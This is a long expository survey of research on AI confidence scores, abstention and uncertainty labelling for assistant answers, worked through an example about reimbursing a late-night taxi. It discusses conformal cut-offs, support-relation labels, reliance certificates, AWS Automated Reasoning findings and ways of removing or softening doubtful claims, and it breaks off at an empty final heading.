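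A confidence score works only for ranking answers. The model got about 62 per cent of the questions wrong, and both kinds of score had a calibration error of about 0.4. With errors that large, a cut-off of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of being right. The error also depends heavily on the subject. On multiple-choice questions, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.12 to 0.14 in biology and 0.44 to 0.47 in law. A company that tested its assistant on one subject would learn little about how far to trust its scores on another.

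Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran tested how well stated confidence and token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence got 0.51 to 0.68 and token probabilities got 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was usually better than token probabilities at predicting whether the model would later give its answer.

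The score can also come from sampling several answers to the same question and treating agreement among them as a sign of confidence. One such score, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement, and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

This fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. If the assistant answers "60 euros" ten times out of ten, its self-agreement is perfect even if the limit is 40. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five small models from different developers in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They found that when a model's answers were very consistent, other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong.

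They therefore add two quantities. The first is the model's disagreement with itself, measured as 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. The second is that same average similarity minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a comparison group of models. Suppose that one of four other models also gives the answer 60 euros, and that answers count as either identical or completely different. Self-disagreement is 0, similarity to the other models is 0.25, and the total is 0 + (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. The model's similarity to itself cancels out in the sum, so the total depends only on how much its answers differ from the comparison group's.

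Hamidieh and colleagues compared the total with self-disagreement on ten tasks, using ten samples for each. The samples came either from one model or from five models that each answered twice. On the measure where guessing gives 0.5, the average gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and 0.13 on translation from German. In a separate test on short factual questions, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

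Comparing models helps most when a question has one correct answer. Gains were small on mathematics problems with written reasoning and on questions about scientific papers, where correct answers can differ in form. Models that learned the same misconception will also agree on it. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 73.0 per cent of the remaining answers were correct after the least certain fifth were discarded using the total score, compared with 75.0 per cent using self-disagreement.

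### Setting the cut-off with held-out claims

If the scores are unreliable, a company can choose its cut-offs based on how claims with those scores turned out. *Conformal* methods do this with a held-out set, meaning claims with known answers that nobody used to build the checker. The 1,000 claims in the earlier table can serve as an example.

1. For each claim, record how much probability the checker gave to the wrong verdict. For a true claim at 0.95 this is 0.05, and for a false claim at 0.95 it is 0.95.
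2. Choose a target, such as 90 per cent. Sort the recorded numbers from smallest to largest and take the 901st, because 90 per cent of 1,001 is 900.9. The extra one stands for the new claim. Here, the 901st number is 0.85.
3. For a new claim, keep every verdict that would leave at most 0.85 for the other. In other words, keep "true" if its probability is at least 0.15, and do the same for "false".
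4. Label the claim "supported" if only "true" remains, "unsupported" if only "false" remains, and "indeterminate" if both remain.

A claim at 0.95 keeps only "true", because the checker gives "false" 0.05. A claim at 0.85 keeps both verdicts and becomes indeterminate. The result happens to match the cheaper labelling found earlier, although the method doesn't use costs. With a more accurate checker, the number from step 2 can fall below 0.5. Some claims will then keep neither verdict, so a system needs a rule for that case.

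If new claims come from the same source as the held-out ones, the remaining set will contain the right verdict at least 90 per cent of the time on average. This guarantee is weak, because a set containing both verdicts always counts as correct. A checker could return both verdicts for 80 per cent of claims, be wrong about half of the rest, and still reach 90 per cent. The set also doesn't show why the checker is uncertain, and Wen and colleagues observe that confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer.

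Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, control the error rate among the answers a system actually gives, which is the number readers are more likely to care about. Their method tries a range of cut-offs on the held-out set. For each one, it measures the error rate among the accepted answers and adds a safety margin. It picks the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping this total within a chosen limit. If no cut-off passes, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

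One of their margins is √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*), where *n* is the number of accepted answers and γ is the tolerated chance that the margin is too small. Suppose the company wants at most 20 per cent of "supported" claims to be false, and tolerates a 5 per cent chance of exceeding that limit. Among the 600 claims at 0.85 or above, 15 per cent are false. The margin is just under 5 points, so this cut-off barely passes. But trying more cut-offs raises the chance that one passes by luck, so if the company tries two, it has to divide the 5 per cent between them. This raises the margin to 5.5 points, and the cut-off fails. The stricter cut-off of 0.95, with 10 per cent false and a margin of 6.8 points, still passes.

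Dong and Shinnou tested seven older, fairly small models on two sets of questions, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They split the questions in half at random 100 times, each time setting the cut-off on one half and measuring errors on the other. The table shows results for four of the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a sharper margin than the one above. All figures are percentages except the count of failed runs.

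| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Runs out of 100 with no usable cut-off, 5% limit | Answered, 5% limit | Answered, 10% limit | Error rate among answers, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 0 | 62.1 | 99.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 | 4 | 39.0 | 83.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3 | 34 | 23.8 | 51.7 | 8.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9 | 99 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 8.6 |

The method kept average errors below 10 per cent for every model here, and it showed how many questions had to go unanswered to achieve this. Reducing Qwen2.5-3B's errors from 16.3 per cent to below 10 per cent meant leaving almost half the questions unanswered. With the simpler margin and a 5 per cent limit, six of the seven models had no usable cut-off in any of the 100 runs.

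The proof does not quite cover these experiments. It requires a list of cut-offs fixed in advance and a margin that allows for trying all of them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou used the scores in the held-out set as cut-offs and left out that allowance. They appeal to fixed-sequence testing, which tries the cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their printed algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the loosest cut-off that passes.

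That may matter when few runs find a cut-off. Vicuna-7B found one in a single run at the 5 per cent limit, and the error rate in that run was 5.7 per cent. On the other set of questions, Vicuna-13B found a cut-off in 14 runs, with an average error rate of 5.5 per cent. The guarantee allows some error rates above the limit because it counts a run with no cut-off as a success. Someone who gets a cut-off only after many failed runs has good reason to distrust it.

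Even a flawless proof would guarantee only average performance on questions similar to those in the held-out set, with correctness judged in the same way. For TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, so an answer with a wrong date could still count as correct. If a company sets its cut-off using questions about expenses and employees then start asking about tax law, the guarantee no longer applies.

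The limit on the error rate also does not apply to any single claim. Suppose that 80 per cent of an assistant's answers are about everyday expenses, with 2.5 per cent of them wrong, and 20 per cent are about foreign travel, with 40 per cent wrong. The overall error rate is 10 per cent. An employee planning a trip abroad who reads "at most 10 per cent of supported claims are wrong" will trust the answer far too much.

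### Telling the model the costs

A company could also state the score for each outcome in the prompt and let the model decide, without a separate rule. Zong and colleagues tested this with a prompt that gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

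After each "I don't know", the model had to give its best guess. The guesses show whether the answers it withheld would have been right.

With these payoffs, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when *p* is above a cut-off of 0.7. The table compares the prompt with a method that asks for confidence and keeps the highest-scoring answers. The two are matched to answer the same share of PopQA questions. All figures are percentages.

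| Model | Wrong when simply asked to answer | Answered by both methods | Wrong among answers, ranked by stated confidence | Wrong among answers, with announced payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3 | 56.4 | 32.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4 | 70.6 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3 | 44.7 | 57.1 | 51.5 |

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improves the quality of abstention by 28.7 per cent on average. They measure quality as the share of wrong guesses a model withholds minus the share of right ones. Results varied widely between models, from a gain of about 78 per cent for Llama and 16 per cent for Gemini to a loss of 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The appendix lists GPT-5.5 as the identifier for the model called GPT-5 mini, so it is unclear which one produced those results.

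The models did badly under the payoffs in the prompt. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, while saying "I don't know" every time would have earned 0.4. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.45 with a simpler prompt that told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, because it then answered only 29 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent of those wrong. Zong and colleagues regard that as too much abstention, but it suits the payoffs they announced.

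The payoffs still had some effect. Without them, GPT-5 mini answered 76 per cent of the questions instead of 56, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36 to 43 per cent. Removing the request for a confidence score cut the share of questions answered to 25 per cent, and the model withheld many more correct answers.

More extreme payoffs show that the model wasn't following Chow's rule. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was at least 99.4 per cent sure. But the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8 to 42.5 per cent. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a correct answer, it should never have answered. It abstained more, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it had right.

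Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same insensitivity with penalties from 0 to 100. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing, so a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 4 gives a cut-off of 0.8, the same as penalties of 10 for an error and 2 for abstaining. As the penalties rose, the models kept answering nearly every question, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide.

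Wang and colleagues then applied the cut-off to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This supports keeping the confidence score separate from the decision, since a one-line program applied the penalties better than the models did.

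Yet all ten models scored below zero, the score they would have received for never answering. The cut-off was right for calibrated scores, but GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.58 on these questions. A company that applies Chow's rule directly to such scores will accept far too many wrong claims. It should first measure how often claims at each score are true, and if no group of scores is reliable enough to meet the cut-off, it should label all the claims indeterminate.

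## The case for more than three labels

A checker might score both "The company will reimburse a taxi taken at 23:40" and "The limit is 60 euros" at 0.6 and mark both indeterminate. A timetable would settle the first claim but not the second, yet the employee sees the same score and label for both.

"Supported" has a similar weakness. It covers both a sentence copied from the travel policy and a conclusion the assistant drew by combining several clauses. The copied sentence is wrong only if the policy is wrong or out of date, while the conclusion may also rest on bad reasoning. People who want more labels think readers should know what kind of support a claim has or lacks, so they can tell what to check.

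### Kinds of support

Sarkar and colleagues propose dividing "supported" into *support relations*, which describe how a statement derives from its source. Their candidates include quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on added assumptions. A deduction must be true if the source is true, whereas an induction is only likely to be. The table applies these relations to the taxi policy, with some expense records added for the induction.

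| Relation | Claim | What the employee would check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "The company reimburses taxis when no public transport runs" | Whether the policy is current |
| Paraphrase | "You can claim a taxi if there are no buses or trains" | Whether the new wording leaves anything out, such as trams |
| Deduction | "If a strike stops all public transport, the company reimburses taxis" | Whether the conclusion follows |
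| Induction | "The company paid for all twelve late taxis this year, so it will pay for yours" | Whether the earlier rides were similar |
| Support that depends on an assumption | "The company will reimburse a taxi taken at 23:40" | Whether anything runs at 23:40 |

Sarkar and colleagues treat the last relation as a kind of support, while under a three-label scheme the same claim would usually be indeterminate. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the policy supports the claim only once someone adds a fact. This is a good argument for giving assumption-dependent claims their own label.

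To show why the differences matter, Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial AI systems a short report on a fictional company, Acme Corporation, and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system answered "$847.2 million", and another repeated the report's wording, "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". A third rounded the figure to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$ 847.2 million", which assumes that the person asking meant total revenue.

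All four answers would count as supported. But someone copying the figure into a spreadsheet would want to know about the rounding, and someone interested in a single product line would want to know about the assumption.

The problem is worse with a question such as "Is Acme doing well?" A system has to decide whether revenue growth matters more than phrases like "strong performance", and how much growth counts as doing well. A checker that labels the resulting judgment "supported" gives it the same label as a revenue figure copied from the page. Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see this label won't ask how the source supports the answer.

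Sarkar and colleagues have not tested this proposal on readers. They plan to collect possible relations from philosophy and linguistics, then keep those that trained annotators can tell apart and whose differences matter in use, for example to someone reading the answer.

The second condition would shorten the list. For example, a reader would check the Acme answers "$847.2 million" and "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" in the same way, so there is little reason to label them differently.

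Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that tacit premises could also expand the category for added assumptions to include nearly everything. They describe the fourth Acme answer as a paraphrase, but it also depends on an assumption about the word "revenue". Even the deduction about the strike assumes that the policy still applies on strike days.

Checkers could limit the category to cases where a realistic alternative to the assumption would change the answer. This would include an answer that assumes there is no night bus, but not one that assumes cats are animals. Checkers would still disagree about what is realistic, but they would have to name the alternative they had in mind.

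### Can people and models apply finer labels?

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar set of labels to 5,199 sentences from real summaries and answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested the source sentences behind each one and labelled each link as quotation, compression, inference or other. Eight graduate students then corrected the links and labels. Even with GPT-4o's help, the work took about 510 hours, or six minutes a sentence.

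Different annotators labelled a tenth of the examples again. The table shows their agreement on Fleiss's kappa.

| Texts | Agreement on the source sentences | Agreement on the relation |
|---|---|---|
| One source document, Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| One source document, English | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Several source documents, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Several source documents, English | 0.60 | 0.49 |

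In every row, annotators agreed less about how a source supported a sentence than about which source supported it. The difference is only about 0.1, but the annotators could see GPT-4o's suggestions, which probably raised both figures. A kappa of 0.49 is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is low for a label that readers are supposed to act on.

The definitions also vary. Zhu and colleagues count a paraphrase as compression. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the labels quotation, compression and inference from *TROVE*, but its definition of quotation includes close paraphrases. Sarkar and colleagues would keep paraphrase separate from quotation and compression. The fourth Acme answer could therefore be a quotation, a compression or a paraphrase, depending on whose definitions the annotator follows.

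Wei and colleagues tested whether models can label their own answers. After each sentence, the model had to list the source sentences it had used and how its own sentence related to each. Each of these links counted as correct only if the document, the source sentence and the relation all matched a reference answer that experts had checked. The F1 score combines the share of the model's links that were correct with the share of the reference links that it found.

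OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 17.9 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9. Wei and colleagues raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 32.5 to 51.2 by training it for the task. The trained model scored 92.4 when they ignored the sentences and relations and checked only whether it cited the right documents.

These scores probably understate how well the models can label. A model loses marks if it leaves out a point from the reference answer or cites a different sentence that contains the same fact. GPT-5's answers overlapped less with the reference answers than Gemini's did, which may partly explain GPT-5's low score.

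Models did best on quotation and much worse on compression and inference, and this pattern is harder to explain away. It is a problem for the case for finer labels because the labels are least reliable where readers need them most. A reader can confirm a quotation by searching for the words, but has to think to check an inference.

The dataset also can't show how a model handles unsupported claims. Experts revised or discarded any answer containing a sentence that its sources didn't fully support, and Wei and colleagues dropped the label "other", which Zhu and colleagues had used for contradictions among other things. If the only labels are quotation, compression and inference, a model has to give an invented claim one of them. The obvious choice is "inference", which makes the claim look legitimate. A scheme that distinguishes several kinds of support therefore still needs labels for unsupported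 claims.

Training a model to produce better labels can make its answers worse. When Wei and colleagues rewarded their model only for correct links, its labelling score rose from 51.2 to 60.3, but its score for how closely the answers matched the reference wording fell from 42.2 to 24.6.

### Different reasons for "indeterminate"

Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, distinguish three reasons an answer may be uncertain: the outcome may vary, the model may lack information, or the question may be ambiguous.

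An answer can be indeterminate for different reasons, and each calls for a different response. Nobody can give an exact time for a drive across Manhattan, so the best answer is a range, such as 20 to 45 minutes. If a model's training ended before a car came out, the system can look up the details. If someone asks about a car's fuel economy without specifying city or motorway driving, the system can give both figures or ask which one they want. With a single "indeterminate" label for all three cases, the reader can't tell which response is needed.

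Prabhudesai and colleagues looked for signs of each reason in repeated answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Across 25 sampled answers per question, ambiguous questions often produced two or more clusters. Questions with variable outcomes tended to produce a single wide cluster around the expected value, and questions about a fictional car produced answers spread thinly over many values.

These are illustrations from a few invented scenarios about cars, without error rates, and the model is several generations old. The reasons also overlap, so a label that names one would leave out the others. Someone who asks how long it takes to get from New York to London by train may mean London in Ontario, or may have meant to write "plane". Once they explain, the model may still not know the flight time, which also varies with the wind.

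### The reliance certificate

Many questions have no document that could settle them. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose labels for recommendations that answer such questions. They define *epistemic warrant* as the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. Nobody can observe this range directly, so they estimate it with a *reliance certificate*, which records whether a model changes its recommendation under four kinds of test.

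One of their examples is the question "Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students?" Suppose a model recommends a laptop. The table shows how the certificate would test that recommendation.

| Test | What the tester does | Example | Label if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Repeats the prompt | The same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | Rewords it without changing the decision | "Is a tablet or a laptop preferable?" or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
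| T2 | Narrows the context | Engineering students, art students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | Widens or shifts the context | Students of all ages, high-school students | Basic Warrant |

The label comes from the earliest test that the recommendation fails. If it passes all four, it gets Strong Warrant.

Suppose the model answers "laptop" all ten times and still chooses the laptop when the options are in reverse order. When the tester asks which is *worse*, the model answers "tablet", which is consistent. It then recommends a laptop for seven narrower groups of students but a tablet for art students. The recommendation gets Conditional Warrant, so the student knows that the choice depends on their subject. It would get the same label even if it then passed every T3 test, because success in wider contexts can't make up for a failure in a narrower one.

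If the model had recommended a laptop for every group of college students but a tablet for younger children, the label would be Basic Warrant. The advice would apply to any college student, but a parent shouldn't use it for a child at primary school. If the model had switched to the tablet when the options were listed in reverse order, the label would be No Warrant, because their order shouldn't affect the decision.

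A certificate can differ sharply from the model's stated confidence. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether it is better for a music artist to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for one with 1,000 seats. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and Meta's llama-3.3-70b both reported 100 per cent confidence in their choices, but both recommendations got No Warrant. Each model changed its choice when asked the same question again and when asked it in different words.

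### Testing the certificate

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 prompts on 22 everyday and professional topics, each offering two options. They used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to produce variations of them. Eighteen people then judged whether each of 24 variations was narrower than the original, broader, related, or about equally broad. For 23 of the 24, a majority gave the intended answer.

The researchers tested the labels on another 40 prompts, in ten sets of four. Each set had one prompt for every level of warrant. Subject experts wrote five of the sets, and other experts reviewed the five that the researchers wrote. In all six models tested, the average label stayed the same or rose as the intended level rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant in five. The exception was gpt-4.1-nano, an older and smaller OpenAI model, which changed its answers so easily that 36 of the 40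 prompts got No Warrant.

The trend describes averages, but a user sees one label on one recommendation. The certificate's label matched the one the experts intended for 60 per cent of the prompts with the best model, gpt-5.6-sol, and for 30 per cent with gpt-4.1-nano. Giving every prompt the same label would have matched 25 per cent.

Vardi and Sedoc also compared the labels with human judgment. They asked 63 people to choose between the options in the 100 original prompts, which gave about 21 choices per prompt. They measured consensus as the difference between the number of people choosing each option, divided by the total, so a split of 15 to 5 gives 0.5. Recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be on questions where people agreed more. The correlation was positive for all seven models in this test, ranging from 0.15 to 0.59, and was statistically significant for six.

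The results also show which labels add information. Adding the rewording test to the repetition test significantly improved the prediction of consensus for six of the seven models. Adding the narrower contexts helped for four models, and adding the wider contexts helped for none. Only 1 to 14 recommendations per model got Basic Warrant, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference between Basic and Strong. For now, the evidence that people need both labels is weak.

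Consensus is an odd yardstick because it measures how much people agree with each other, regardless of whether they agree with the model. If everyone chose the train as the safer way to travel and a model consistently chose the motorcycle, the model's Strong Warrant would count as a success for the certificate. The results on expert prompts are somewhat reassuring, because whenever experts had named a preferred option and the certificate gave any label above No Warrant, the model had chosen that option.

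People can also disagree about a question that has a clear answer. Participants split about 64 to 36 when asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. This low consensus reflects the participants more than the energy sources, since few scientists would find the question difficult.

The most serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned that tablets can't run word processors, it will recommend laptops however often someone repeats, rewords, narrows or widens the question, and the recommendation will get Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest testing each model on a varied set of recommendations before using it. That would expose a model that never changes its answers, but it could easily miss one whose answers are fixed on only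 a single subject.

The label also depends on how many contexts the tester tries. Suppose each narrower context has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing the recommendation. With the eight contexts that Vardi and Sedoc used, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. With twenty contexts it is 64 per cent. One change is enough for the label Conditional Warrant, so a tester who tries more contexts is more likely to give the same advice this weaker label.

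Vardi and Sedoc limit the tests to "reasonable" contexts but deliberately leave that word undefined, so someone has to decide which possibilities deserve attention. This is Sarkar and colleagues' difficulty with tacit premises again. The tests also need about 30 extra queries for each recommendation, which may be too many for a routine question.

### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon already sells a checker, Automated Reasoning checks, with more than three possible results. It is part of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications with language models. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system turns it into logical rules. Several language models then translate each question and answer into formal statements, and a solver compares these with the rules.

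The Amazon Web Services reference page *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists seven possible findings. The table shows how they would apply to the taxi policy if the system translated it correctly.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises establish the claim | Nothing runs tonight, and the assistant promises reimbursement |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules or premises | Nothing runs tonight, and the assistant refuses reimbursement |
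| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on assumptions that the input doesn't supply | The assistant promises reimbursement for a taxi at 23:40 |
| Impossible | The premises or rules contradict each other | The employee writes that nothing runs tonight and that a bus leaves at 23:50 |
| Translation ambiguous | The input has more than one valid interpretation | The employee asks about a taxi "at twelve" |
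| Too complex | The input exceeds what the system can process | The assistant works through hundreds of past claims |
| No translations | The system finds nothing it can compare with the rules | The assistant gives a limit of 60 euros, and the rules have no term for a limit |

According to the documentation, "satisfiable" marks claims that depend on assumptions. The findings "valid", "invalid", "satisfiable" and "impossible" are the four results a solver can get by testing a claim and its negation. The other three findings describe problems with the translation or the size of the input. The system therefore uses different labels for an open question and a failed check.

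For each satisfiable finding, the system also returns one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. For the 23:40 taxi, the two scenarios would differ in the bus timetable. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises developers to compare the scenarios to find the missing condition. Developers can then add the condition to the answer, ask the user about it, or send the answer with a warning.

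A satisfiable finding can also result from a gap in the rules. In one of AWS's examples, a rule makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have worked for more than 12 months. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible and the assistant says yes, the claim is valid. If the employee doesn't mention how long they have worked there, the claim is satisfiable.

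Suppose the employee has worked there for six months and the assistant still answers yes. Most people would expect "invalid", but under the rule as written the claim is satisfiable. The rule makes people with longer service eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. The taxi policy has a similar problem, because "when" may or may not mean "only when". Asking the employee for more information wouldn't help, because somebody has to correct the rule.

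"Valid" also covers only the parts of an answer that the system managed to translate. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no term for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but an application that displays only "valid" would leave that out.

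The overall result for an answer is the worst of its findings, and AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim. If the system can't interpret one claim and finds that another contradicts the policy, the overall result is "translation ambiguous". The contradiction is still recorded in the individual findings, so an application should show the findings to the reader.

### Which extra labels are worth the cost?

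More labels give readers more to learn and annotators more to disagree about. Labels such as "Conditional Warrant" and "satisfiable" mean little to someone who only wants to know whether they can take a taxi. AWS avoids much of this problem because its findings go to developers, who can read the documentation and decide what to show users.

An extra label is useful to a reader only if it changes what they do. Separating "supported if nothing runs at 23:40" from "no document mentions a limit" is useful because the employee would look up a timetable in the first case and call the finance department in the second. These labels also need no explanation, since they state the condition instead of naming a category.

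The case for dividing "supported" is weaker. Quotation marks already identify a quotation, and a link to the source lets readers compare a paraphrase with the original. A warning that a claim is an inference would be more useful, but models are poor at recognising inferences, and people often disagree about them. A company could still record whether each claim is a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference for auditors, who have time to learn the definitions and check doubtful cases. To justify showing these labels to ordinary readers, it would need separate evidence that they change what those readers do.

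## The case for changing the answer instead of labelling it

Even a precise label leaves the reader to check the doubtful claim. An employee who sees "The limit is 60 euros" marked indeterminate still has to call the finance department, and may take the taxi without calling. People who favour changing the answer think the system should deal with the claim before anyone reads it. It could remove the claim, replace it with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true, or ask for the fact that would settle it.

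### Removing the claim

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared removal with highlighting in an experiment on 148 employees of their own company. Each participant played a journalist writing about four little-known people, using biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies came from the FActScore dataset, in which human annotators had marked each small fact as true or false. On average, 43 per cent of the facts were false.

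Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check. At the end, they rated how much they trusted the system. The experiment therefore measured correct reliance as well as trust.

| Version | Participants | Trust (1 to 5) | Rated correctness (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
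|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 27 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted in orange | 29 | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted in blue | 30 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts replaced by "[..]" | 33 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts replaced by vaguer wording | 29 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or softening the false facts led to significantly higher trust and rated correctness than the other three versions. It also led to significantly more correct judgments than highlighting the false facts, but not significantly more than leaving the text unchanged. Do and Geyer conclude that both methods calibrate trust better than the original text. Their evidence is mainly the trust ratings, which don't show whether people trust the right statements. The differences in opening Wikipedia were not significant.

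Removal did not make the answers seem significantly worse. Participants gave the shortened biographies the lowest average rating for completeness, 3.07 against 3.45 for the originals, but the difference could be due to chance. Do and Geyer suggest that participants knew too little about the people to notice what was missing. An employee who had asked about the taxi limit would notice straight away if the answer left it out.

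In this experiment, human annotators had identified the false facts, so all of those and nothing else were removed. The remaining text was true, and the extra trust was deserved. An automatic checker will get some claims wrong. Suppose it checks 60 true claims and 40 false ones, and removes 80 per cent of the false claims and 10 per cent of the true ones. Readers then see 62 claims, 8 of them false, and never learn that 6 true claims are missing. If their trust rises as much as it did in the experiment, some of it will be misplaced.

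The damage also depends on what the system treats as doubtful. In Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia sample, removing every claim that Wikipedia didn't support would delete almost a third of the claims, although Wikipedia contradicted very few of them.

Readers can't check text hidden behind a "[..]" mark, because the mark shows that something is missing but not what to look up. Do and Geyer chose the mark after interviewing six people, most of whom wanted to know that text was missing without reading a long notice. They suggest letting readers uncover the hidden text by moving the mouse over the mark, which would turn it into something close to a label. They also warn against applying their findings to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

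### Making the claim less specific

Do and Geyer illustrate softening by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". In their experiment, they knew which facts were false and corrected the new wording by hand. A working system has neither advantage, so it needs another way to decide how vague to be.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, base the decision on how widely a model's own answers vary.

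1. Ask the model the same question many times, and group answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others, closest in meaning first. This produces a series of growing sets.
3. Have a language model write a claim for each set that covers the answers inside it and excludes the rest.
4. Use held-out questions to find what share of the model's answers a claim must cover to reach the target accuracy.

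Suppose the question is when a small theatre opened, and the model answers it 100 times.

| Answers in the set | How many of the 100 answers it covers | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 40 | The theatre opened in 1954 |
| 1954, 1955 | 55 | The theatre opened in 1954 or 1955 |
| 1952, 1954, 1955, 1957 | 75 | The theatre opened in the 1950s |
| The same years, 1946 and 1961 | 95 | The theatre opened in the mid-twentieth century |
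| All the answers, including 1932 | 100 | The theatre opened in the twentieth century |

If the target is 80 per cent, and claims on the held-out questions reach it once they cover at least 70 per cent of the answers, the system uses the narrowest claim that covers that share, so the exact year becomes "the 1950s". As with the conformal cut-offs for confidence scores, the target applies to the average over similar questions, not to this particular claim.

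Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for GPT-4. They set the thresholds on half the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer. It stayed within the guaranteed range, near the lower limit, so the method made claims only slightly vaguer than the target required. The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions from Google searches, which were easier for the model.

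Jiang and colleagues report that a small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2 per cent on SimpleQA. The comparison favours the small model because they changed the grading so that it didn't penalise less specific answers. For example, "the 1950s" counts as right when the true answer is 1954. The result shows that a model can avoid errors by being vague, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the small model has more factual knowledge than GPT-4o.

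Simply telling a model to be vaguer worked less well. The model often replaced names with "someone" or "something" and didn't adjust the wording to how uncertain it was. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples of their own rewriting, then used it to soften claims in biographies. Accuracy improved, and the trained model followed the requested confidence level more closely than the untrained one.

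One of its rewrites shows how softening a claim can go wrong. The original claim was that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. At a moderate confidence level, the model shortened the date to 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which doesn't help a reader work out his age.

How vague an answer can usefully be depends on the reader's decision. "The limit is between 50 and 70 euros" is enough for an employee planning a 30-euro ride, but doesn't help one planning a 55-euro ride. The range also has no more support in the travel policy than "60 euros" had, because it comes from the model's guesses. And if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, there are no other answers to include, so the claim doesn't change.

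### Asking for the missing fact

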